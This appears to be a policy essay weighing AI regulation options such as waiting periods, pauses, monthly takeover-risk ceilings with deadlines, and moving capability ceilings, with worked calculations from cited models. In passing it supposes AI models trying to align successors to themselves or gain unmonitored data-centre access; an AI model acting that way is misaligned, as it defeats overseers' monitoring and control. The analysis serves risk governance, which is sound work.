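Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to enforce these rules, since they could see which models researchers use and what for. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says companies aren't giving evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Enforcement would require access to AI research records, which are some of a company's most commercially sensitive documents and the ones it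 is least willing to share. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could help, because operators can wipe an AI's memory after an inspection.

Inspectors would also have to watch the company's customers. Once a new model is on sale, an outside firm could use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for its compute rule, and would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An age limit needs the same agreement, and it also needs to cover smaller AI companies, which could otherwise use a newly released model for research that its developer is not yet allowed to do with it.

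### Why not stop altogether?

thezvi supports several of Amodei's principles but doubts that the first two, risk assessment and testing, would have teeth. A careless company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps a separate one as its own policy. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law that only requires tests adds little unless somebody can act on the results. Amodei's regulator could block a model, which partly answers this, but the regulator would depend on the same reports and tests.

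Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals but doesn't trust Anthropic to support them. He wrote on social media that the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei writes that he now opposes broad federal limits on state safety laws. Bullock suggests a good test, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

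Common Dreams also reports criticism from people who think the plan permits too much. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious objection to the safety thresholds but not to a fixed wait, which requires no such judgement. However, the wait is too short to replace the thresholds.

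In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses people's intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough.

The permanent ban is a level cap, so safety evidence could never raise it without a new law. The pause could end much sooner, once Congress has regulated AI, even if researchers have not shown the next models to be safe. If the regulations were weak, the bill could therefore allow rapid progress to resume below the level of superintelligence.

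Amodei rejects a halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could accept the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait, and probably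 a short pause as well, but it couldn't stop for many years unless China stopped too.

thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about diplomacy. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be made safe, and thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic could manage that or would notice in time if it couldn't.

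In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

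Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does, because a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Amodei would reply that the same models are among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That argument depends on Anthropic's models being safe enough to trust with that defense, which a 14-day wait can't establish.

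## A monthly risk limit with a deadline for development

A waiting period applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, so the AI Futures Project would rather limit the danger itself, if someone could measure it. Under the option it considers best if done well, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each frontier company creates, which here mainly means the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. The US government would then require every company to stay below a threshold, such as 1 percent a month.

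The project also aims to keep the United States ahead of China, which limits how long companies can delay. Nobody knows how quickly safety research will reduce the danger, so a company that must become safer before it advances may need more time than the American lead provides.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project bases its example on guesses about a period it calls takeoff, which starts when AI can do all the coding at an AI company and ends when it beats the best human experts at practically every mental task. The example has three frontier companies. Assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the risk limit in force, they expect the chance to be about 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China.

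The project gives the result without the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Monthly probabilities don't simply add up, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. Hazards do add up. If H is the hazard summed over all months and companies, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 40 percent corresponds to H = −ln(0.6) = 0.51. Dividing by three companies and 18 months gives

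0.51 ÷ (3 × 18) = 0.0095,

or just under 1 percent per company per month.

The 18-month figure is for a takeoff at full speed, but the limit would slow companies down. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same total would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month. If three companies each created a hazard of exactly 1 percent a month for 30 months, the total risk would reach 59 percent. A fourth company would raise it further, because the threshold applies to each company separately.

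The project calls even 1 percent "enormously high". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the FAA's limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

The project would set the monthly limit somewhat above the average, because the early months of takeoff are probably safer than the later ones. It would also adjust the limit to what China does. If China regulated its own companies, the United States could do the same, and if China sped up, the United States could relax the limit. This ceiling can therefore rise for a reason unrelated to safety evidence.

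### More capability for a better safety case

A risk limit sets no maximum for capability. Suppose a company's risk is 0.8 percent a month and it wants to train a stronger model. If assessors expect the new model to raise the risk to 1.5 percent, the company has to wait. If it improves its monitoring and containment until they expect 0.9 percent, it can go ahead immediately. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because an extra month with more capable AIs produces more useful safety research than an extra month with weaker ones.

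Companies could also reduce risk without slowing down. They might agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down would help somewhat, but withdrawing the model would help much more. Unlike a limit on compute, a risk limit rewards the company for withdrawing the model.

Even so, the project thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to get down to 1 percent. They would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that the companies would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

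A monthly estimate leaves out some important effects. A company's own risk may be low while foreign rivals steal or copy its models. The company may also satisfy the assessors month after month without doing the long-term research that will make later models safe.

### Can anyone estimate a monthly risk?

Under the proposal, the government would appoint several independent assessors and give each employee-level access to every frontier company. The assessors would estimate each company's risk over a stated future period, because waiting for a record of actual catastrophes would be too late. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

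The assessors would first have to agree on what they were estimating. An AI takeover would probably happen in steps, and it could be defined by an early one, such as when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or a late one, such as when more than a billion people are dead. The AI Futures Project prefers an early sign because governments could still act on it, but admits that early signs are vaguer and harder to agree on.

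A monthly risk limit would have little existing practice to build on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. Many also report "marginal risk", the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists quantitative risk assessment as a research goal, partly because better estimates would reduce the need for large safety margins.

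*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that a probability of catastrophe loses much of its meaning for frontier AI because nobody can list all the events that might cause one. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because it knows what a fire is and has seen many of them. The paper proposes alternating between writing plausible scenarios and estimating the probability and losses of each. This would make an assessor's reasoning easier to check, but the total risk estimate would still omit whatever nobody had imagined.

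Experience wouldn't correct a bad estimate quickly either. At a true risk of 1 percent a month, a year passes without catastrophe 89 percent of the time, and at 5 percent a month, 54 percent of the time. An assessor who underestimated the risk fivefold would probably look right for a year. Near misses and smaller incidents would provide more evidence, but assessors would have to judge how closely those events resembled a catastrophe.

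Companies would have a strong incentive to influence the estimates. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 2.4 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, so the company is over the 1 percent limit. If it persuades the most worried assessor to say 2.0, the average falls to 0.97 and the company may proceed, although that assessor still puts the risk at twice the limit. Using the median would make pressure on one assessor less useful, but it would also ignore an assessor who had found something the others missed.

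METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial run of such a limit. Participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which a monthly risk limit would require. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a company that dislikes METR's findings could still withdraw access. A law guaranteeing access would help prevent this.

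Political abuse would be harder to prevent. A government could choose assessors likely to be harsh on a company it disliked, and using equal weights for every company wouldn't stop that. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit would at least slow all the frontier companies equally.

### A promise about danger and a promise about delay

Even if the assessors are honest and accurate, a government might be unable to keep risk low and stay ahead of China. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when it could do both. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's guesses.

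In Gan's model, the regulator promises that monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that AI will reach every level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent the time China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. The limit applies at every level because a rival might overtake a company that fell two years behind, even if the company planned to catch up by the end.

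Compute grows exponentially, whatever the regulator does:

K(t) = K0 × e^(Gt)

In the scenario, it doubles every six months. The company divides it into shares i for customers, x for capability research and s for safety research, which add up to 1. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent.

Capability F runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

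φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models do research faster. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so a company with four times the research compute advances twice as fast.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S:

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

The productivity of safety research, a, is unknown. Gan derives a = 1 from the AI Futures Project's guesses. The function y(s) is 1 when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute and 2.74 when it gets all of it, so twenty times the compute produces less than three times the knowledge per month.

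Finally, the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of capability F for a month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model that nobody has studied yet. Both hazards halve each time safety knowledge, S, increases by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

Slowing down by itself increases the total risk from state hazard, which accumulates each month, but doesn't change the step hazard. Suppose a company takes two months to raise its capability, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.03 for the whole advance. The total is 0.07. If the same advance takes four months, the company operates dangerous models for twice as long, and the total rises to 0.11. Going slowly helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. If safety research halves both hazards before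 the company starts, the total for the four-month advance is 0.055.

### Why productivity must be at least 0.57

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would be likely within about a week.) The company therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of

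2.82 ÷ 0.0492 ≈ 57

which takes 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57. In the units of S, that is ln(57) = 4.05.

With all compute in safety research and productivity at the fitted value, S grows by 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes

4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the reduction takes 34 months, which is too long. To finish in time, safety research would have to be at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value (17.2 ÷ 30).

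The same formula gives the lowest productivity for other ceilings and other amounts of permitted delay:

| Hazard ceiling per company | Full-effort safety research needed at fitted productivity | 4 months' delay allowed | 12 months' delay allowed | 24 months' delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% a month | 17.2 months | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 1% a month | 19.3 months | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
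| 0.5% a month | 22.2 months | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

At the fitted research productivity, halving the ceiling adds only 2.9 months, however strict the ceiling already is. A strict limit therefore adds less time than it might seem to if research is productive. If productivity is a quarter of the fitted value, each halving adds almost a year.

These figures are minimums for any policy, because they assume that the company spends all its compute on safety for the whole period, in which case it would never build the final model. The company also faces step hazard, which the calculation leaves out.

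### Learn first, then follow the old path

Gan next looks for a policy that keeps both promises. Under "learn-then-replay", the company spends all its compute on safety research for up to a year while capability stays constant. It then follows the full-speed development path, delayed by the number of months it spent on safety research.

This works because compute keeps growing during the wait. After a year the company has four times as much, so 12.5 percent of its compute equals the 50 percent it would have used for capability research a year earlier. It can follow the same capability path at the same speed and put the other 87.5 percent into safety research. Customers get nothing until takeoff ends in month 30.

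At a productivity of 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to the company's safety knowledge, and the 18 months of development add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough. This is more than the 4.05 in the earlier calculation because step hazard is as large as state hazard at the end of the path, so the company needs one more halving to offset it.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over two years | Over five years |
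|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% at productivity 0.69; 2% at 1 | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 8% at productivity 1 | 52% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% at productivity 1 | 51% | 4.7% |

Learn-then-replay cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent, even though the 8 percent figure assumes less productive safety research. Gan finds no policy that works between 0.57 and 0.69, but doesn't rule one out.

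The loss over five years looks small because customers get full service again after takeoff, when AI models are much better and compute is much more plentiful. A company that needs revenue to pay for its chips might not survive 30 months without customers. In the model, compute also keeps growing even when the company earns nothing, which is hard to believe.

The policy also uses all 12 months of permitted delay before development restarts, so the company can't pause again if a model misbehaves in month 25. And someone has to keep enforcing the rule after the learning year, because a company that put half of its now much larger compute back into capability research would finish takeoff only 5.2 months late, much sooner than the rule is meant to allow.

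### A monthly ceiling leaves the total open

A company could also obey the same ceiling by developing at full speed until it reached the limit, in about month 13, and then slowing down just enough to stay there. When Gan simulates this at the fitted productivity, the company also finishes 12 months late, but the risk of catastrophe is 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for a year of learning followed by maximum safety research with the same ceiling and delay.

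Most of the difference comes from doing the safety research early enough to protect the whole path. The company that slows down late spends more than a year at the maximum hazard. In principle, a group of companies could stay at the ceiling for all 30 months and reach a total risk of 77 percent without breaking the rule. Regulators who care about total risk should limit it as well. Gan mentions such a limit and notes that the deadline would cause the same difficulty. To keep total risk below 10 percent, for instance, cumulative hazard could not exceed 0.105.

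A monthly ceiling can increase the total risk if safety research turns out to be weak. Gan repeats the simulation with safety research at half its fitted productivity, adjusting the underlying dangers so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The company that slows down at the ceiling finishes 25 months late, and the risk rises to 82 percent. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it finishes 52 months late with a risk of 95 percent. Each month is safer than the last months of a full-speed takeoff, but the company goes through many more months. If he leaves the underlying dangers unchanged instead, full speed at half productivity carries a 93.5 percent risk. The ceiling lowers it to 88 percent, but the company still misses the deadline.

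A rule that fixes how companies divide their compute determines when each level of capability arrives, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling fixes the risk, so the delay depends on research productivity instead. Scheduled and evidence-contingent capability ceilings differ in the same way.

If the government promises both a monthly risk limit and a deadline, and the two conflict, it has to break one of them. The AI Futures Project would relax the risk threshold if China accelerated, so the deadline would probably take priority under its plan. It would be better to decide this beforehand, because otherwise companies will have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are.

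### When to use the extra year

Safety researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may not apply later, so doing safety research before capabilities advance isn't always best. But postponing the research leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected.

Gan calculates the benefit of pausing for a month as

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for that month. At the start of takeoff, with the usual effort on safety, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It becomes negative shortly before month 16, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge has little hazard left to reduce.

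Stronger models make it better to pause later only if early safety knowledge also becomes less useful. Suppose a company pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute into safety and then continues along the same development path. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff but all knowledge stays useful, an immediate pause is still best. If half the knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30 percent.

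That pause might still break the monthly ceiling. At the scenario's limit of 0.0492, a 12-month pause of this kind fails whenever it begins. At a limit of 0.15, only pauses beginning between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Researchers learn too little about the final models from an earlier pause, and by month 15.8 the hazard has passed the limit. A regulator therefore can't wait indefinitely, even when waiting improves the evidence.

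### How much of this is guesswork?

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Judgement |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | Judgement |
| Risk with outside assessors | About 40% | Judgement, used to derive the productivity of safety research |
| Permitted delay | 12 months | Judgement about how fast China could catch up |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative assumption |
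| Source of the hazard | Half from operating models, half from advancing | Illustrative assumption |
| Timing of the hazard | Three quarters in the second half of the capability range | Illustrative assumption |
| Ceiling | 0.0492 a month | Chosen so that the company slowing down at the limit finishes exactly 12 months late |

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. Gan derives it by treating the AI Futures Project's assessment regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual effort on safety and no growth in compute. For the risk to fall from 75 to 40 percent under those assumptions, each month would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A productivity of 0.57 is therefore 57 percent of a figure based on a guess and a disputable reading of that guess.

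Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, and lowers the ceiling along with the risk, the lowest possible productivity is still 0.57 and learn-then-replay still needs 0.69. With a full-speed risk of 10 percent, the matching limit would be about 0.12 percent per company per month. A law that kept the old ceiling would be much easier to meet and would provide much less protection relative to the danger.

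A slower takeoff of 36 months also changes these bounds only a little, to 0.50 and 0.59. Customers lose 43 percent of five-year service value instead of 13 percent, because they wait until month 48.

The results depend much more on whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. Learn-then-replay assumes that a year of research on a model at the start of takeoff protects people equally well from one that dominates the best human experts. If half the knowledge is lost, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, and would fail even if the fitted value were right. The assumption seems optimistic, given how little OpenAI's tests could establish about Astra, let alone its successors. Research on containing AI in general might carry over better than methods tuned to one model's behaviour.

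Gan also assumes that companies follow the rule, that assessors can observe the hazard, and that the danger ends when takeoff does. Gan represents the rival only as the 12-month limit, so it can't react. But China might speed up if it saw American companies pause for a year, or slow down if it took their example seriously. Regulators shouldn't use the scenario's numbers to set the length of a pause, but the arithmetic behind them shows what to find out before promising both a ceiling and a deadline.

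### Speed limits that respond to what the regulator learns

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a different kind of ignorance, in which the regulator doesn't know what the company knows about its own technology, or exactly how much the company cares about harm to others. The two MIT economists ask which rule does best in the worst case.

In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The company can learn which by scaling up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company learns at least as much as the regulator, and may be more willing to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

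Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple cap on the technology is enough, although the regulator could also tax the company or combine taxes and caps in complicated ways. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it controlled the company but had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go beyond that level and charges no tax below it. The regulator updates the caps as it learns more.

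A small example shows why this works. Suppose full deployment would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 20 if it is bad, and the regulator thinks it is good with a probability of 60 percent. The expected result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so the cap stays at zero. A company that would bear only 5 of the 20 would expect to gain 4 and would deploy immediately if it could. A year later, the evidence has raised the regulator's estimate to 80 percent. Deployment is now worth +4 to society, and the cap rises.

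If the company privately discovers at this point that the technology is bad, it doesn't deploy, because it would lose 5, and society avoids a loss of 20. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back would usually worry the regulator even more. The company's private knowledge can therefore improve the average outcome but never make it worse than what the regulator could have achieved alone. This guarantee holds only on average, since a company that privately put the chance of a good technology at 40 percent would still deploy, at an expected loss to society of 8.

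This result holds for every way the company might learn and for all the risk-seeking preferences that the model allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is the only rule that both gives the best worst-case guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to replace later. A rule that paid the company to scale up within the limit might lead it to continue despite warning signs that only it could see, so the regulator would later want to remove the payment. A regulator that can't bind its successors has good reason to prefer a rule they would keep.

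The rule is a moving ceiling, though Koh and Sanguanmoo call it an adaptive speed limit. The ceiling depends on the date and on the regulator's information, and a company that has held back may catch up to it in one jump. The ceiling can stay where it is after bad news, but it can't fall, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can undo a technology. A government can order a company to switch off an AI model, but the researchers would still know how to build it.

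The theorem also doesn't support raising the ceiling whenever a company presents a convincing safety case, because the company in the model never submits evidence. The ceiling moves only with what the regulator learns for itself, which is a point in favour of embedded evaluators.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if waiting gives society time to make the technology safer. But they consider only one company and no foreign rival, so the only downside of waiting is that the benefits arrive later. Their regulator can always take another year to learn if the information is valuable enough. The theorem doesn't cover a regulator with only 12 months before China caught up. They also leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

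## The same three years under five kinds of limit

The proposals so far limit different things, from training compute to monthly risk, which makes it hard to see how much depends on the rule for raising the limit. An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 points on a capability index that everyone trusts, and that without a limit the frontier would gain 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. A regulator sets the first limit at 105 and then follows one of five rules:

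- A level cap keeps the limit at 105 permanently.
- A rate limit allows 5 points more than the best model at the last yearly measurement, which the regulator makes in months 0, 12 and 24.
- A scheduled ceiling rises to 110 in month 12 and to 115 in month 24.
- An evidence-contingent ceiling rises to the same levels when reviewers accept the safety evidence, which they do in months 8 and 30.
- A combined rule requires both the date and the evidence, so the limit rises in months 12 and 30.

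In a variant of the combined rule, either the date or the evidence is enough, and the limit rises in months 8 and 24.

| Rule | Permitted level in month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (where the frontier would be) | 115 | 130 | 145 | 122.5 |
| Level cap | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Rate limit, if companies always use all of it | 110 | 115 | 115 | 110 |
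| Scheduled ceiling | 110 | 115 | 115 | 110 |
| Evidence-contingent ceiling | 110 | 110 | 115 | 109.7 |
| Both date and evidence | 110 | 110 | 115 | 109.2 |
| Either date or evidence | 110 | 115 | 115 | 110.6 |

All the moving ceilings end at 115, and the averages of the strictest and loosest differ by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of unrestrained progress. As long as the evidence arrives roughly on time, the size of the steps matters much more than what triggers them. But the trigger matters when the evidence doesn't arrive. For example, if reviewers never accept the second package and the schedule continues at 5 points a year, the limit in month 60 is 130 if either condition is enough to raise it, but still 110 if the rule requires both.

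### One number to check

In month 20, an inspector enforcing the scheduled ceiling needs to know the limit, which is 110, and the score of the model she is inspecting. Under the rate limit, she also relies on the best model's measured score from month 12. If that score was 2 points too high, the second-year limit is 112. Companies train up to 112, so even a perfect measurement in month 24 produces a limit of 117. Under the schedule, a 2-point error may lead her to pass or block one model wrongly, but the limit in month 24 is still 115.

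A rate limit also gives companies reasons to distort their scores in both directions. They want a low score when the inspector checks a model against this year's limit, and a high one when she uses the model to set next year's. Under a ceiling, companies benefit only from low scores, so auditors know to look for scores that are too low.

A ceiling that rises on safety evidence is as easy to check as a scheduled one but harder to plan for. Under the schedule, a company can start a long training run in month 22 and reach 115 points in month 26. Under the evidence rule, it would have to stop at 110 and wait until month 30, and in month 22 it can't know how long the wait will be.

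### Waiting at the limit

The frontier reaches 105 in month 4. Under the schedule, companies then wait eight months, as they would under a cap. In month 12 the limit rises by 5 points, which the frontier would normally gain in four months. A company that has kept an almost finished model ready could use all 5 points within days. Its competitors could do the same, and testers would then have to examine all the new models at once.

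There would probably be more competitors by then. Suppose a second company starts 5 points behind the leader and improves at the same speed. It reaches 105 in month 8, so both companies are at the limit when the limit rises. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* warns that capping training compute can use up the leading labs' head start in this way. The blogger felipecalerof similarly argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that capping each company's compute holds back only the leaders while the others catch up. A company that has lost its lead has less room to be cautious later, when caution may matter more.

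### A slope chosen in advance

The schedule and the rate limit both allow 5 points a year because somebody guessed that safety research could keep up with that pace. If each step needs 18 months of research, researchers are ready for 110 in month 18 and for 115 in month 36, but the schedule permits 110 six months too early and 115 a year too early. If each step needs only six months, the schedule permits 110 six months later than necessary and 115 a year later, so people wait longer for better models.

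The forecast of how fast the frontier would advance without a limit can also be wrong. If the frontier would have gained only 4 points a year, it reaches 104, 108 and 112 in months 12, 24 and 36, and the schedule never restrains anyone.

A government or company could base the slope on an assessment and revise it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company evaluate how fast it could advance safely with its current procedures and commit not to go faster. The commitment would not apply if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

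felipecalerof's proposal uses safety evidence in a similar way. The government would cap the total compute each company may use for research and development in a year, and raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case for managing faster progress. Final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one lab in one year, so this cap would also cover most of the experiments that produce better algorithms. A progressive tax would apply just below the cap, and a separate limit on single runs would stop a company from spending its whole allowance on one enormous model. Companies might try to get several allowances by splitting themselves up, so regulators would have to count related firms together.

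In the example, an approved safety case might let a company gain 7 points a year instead of 5. A mistaken approval of this kind is harder to contain than one that allows a single step of 5 extra points, because it adds another 2 points every year until somebody notices.

### What a date promises

Once the government announces that the limit will rise to 115 in month 24, companies will order chips and sign contracts for that month. Suppose one builds a $10 billion data centre for its 115-point model, and interest and depreciation cost it $250 million a month. If the regulator decides in month 23 to postpone the rise by six months, the company could lose up to $1.5 billion, depending on what else it can do with the data centre. It will argue, with some justification, that it relied on a published rule.

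Investors would also rely on the date. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. If the law named the month the next level became legal, analysts would include the new revenue in their forecasts, and a postponement would lower the share price. The regulator would then need much better evidence to postpone a rise than it would have needed to leave the date out of the law.

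*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* treats the same expectation as an advantage, because it makes a temporary pause less likely to become permanent. Companies are more likely to accept a limit if they can count on it rising, but that expectation also makes it harder for a government to hold the limit where it is after learning something alarming.

The combined rule gives companies less reason to expect a rise on the scheduled date, since that date is only the earliest possible one. But if the first rise comes on time in month 12, companies will start to treat month 24 as a promise too. To counteract this, reviewers could publish a list of the evidence they still lack every few months. If a company reads in month 15 that nobody has tested the monitoring of 110-point models, it would be unwise to schedule its next launch for month 24.

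### What the evidence is worth

Suppose the leading company would earn $500 million a month from a 115-point model. Under the evidence rule, it would earn an extra $3 billion if the reviewers accepted the second package in month 24 instead of month 30. A rival still at 108 points gains from a longer delay and might pay experts to find fault with the package. Some of that criticism will be useful, but neither company profits from the accuracy of the verdict itself.

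Adding dates changes when companies have reason to press reviewers for approval. If the rule requires both the date and the evidence, accepting the first package in month 8 doesn't raise the limit any sooner than accepting it in month 12, so companies have little reason to hurry the reviewers before the date. After the date, each month of delay costs them money. If either condition is enough, companies have reason to press only before the date, because after it the limit rises without the evidence. With no dates, they have reason to press every day.

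A company can also improve its chance of approval by applying repeatedly. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad package in ten, their errors are independent, and a company submits a new bad package every month, the chance that at least one is accepted within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 percent. Reviewers should therefore consider earlier failures along with the new submission and require a minimum interval between applications.

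The choice of measure can also favour the applicant if nobody else can check the score. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports this objection to OpenAI's perplexity figures.

### Does delayed progress come back?

If companies quickly make up for lost progress whenever a limit rises, a ceiling may achieve little or even do harm. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In the first, a lab that has paused catches up to an underlying curve of progress as soon as it is allowed to. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays every later model by a year. AI Impacts thinks reality is somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where.

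How much this matters depends on the capability level at which a limit holds companies back. felipecalerof argues that time is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are capable enough for the most useful safety experiments but not yet dangerous. Suppose the window runs from 110 to 115 points.

| Rule | Months in the window if companies catch up at once | Months in the window if progress resumes at the old rate |
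|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 4 |
| Cap of 105, abolished in month 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Scheduled ceiling or rate limit | 12 | 12 |
| Either date or evidence | 16 | 16 |
| Both date and evidence | 18 | 18 |
| Evidence-contingent ceiling | 22 | 22 |

The abolished cap delays the window but adds no time inside it. If companies catch up at once, they jump from 105 to 130 and skip it. Recovering only 40 percent of the lost 25 points would also be enough to skip it, because that would take them to 115. The moving ceilings hold the frontier inside the window whichever model is right, since the next limit still applies after each rise. The evidence rule gives researchers the most time there because reviewers accept the first package early and the second late. It would have given the least if they had accepted the first late and the second early.

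AI progress might catch up after a limit rises, because chips and algorithms keep improving while the limit stands. The same money would then buy a much larger training run, and the prospect of a much better model would attract more money. But labs also learn by doing. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a lab that did one of 10^27 FLOP the year before. A lab held at a low level also misses the revenue, recruits, data and research help that better models would have brought. felipecalerof adds that, over several years, slower AI progress would reduce demand for chips and therefore slow their improvement. The present shortage of computing power might also prevent a large unused stock of it from building up.

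There is little direct evidence, and AI Impacts doubts that a good historical analogue exists. Amodei expects Anthropic to recover some of the time lost to its six-week delay, which is consistent with an outcome between the two models. According to Tech Trenches, he also wrote in October that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Neither case resembles a limit on the whole industry, because rivals kept working. Companies still seem most likely to recover part of the lost time, and more of it after a short pause, because they will have missed less experience and their suppliers won't have slowed down.

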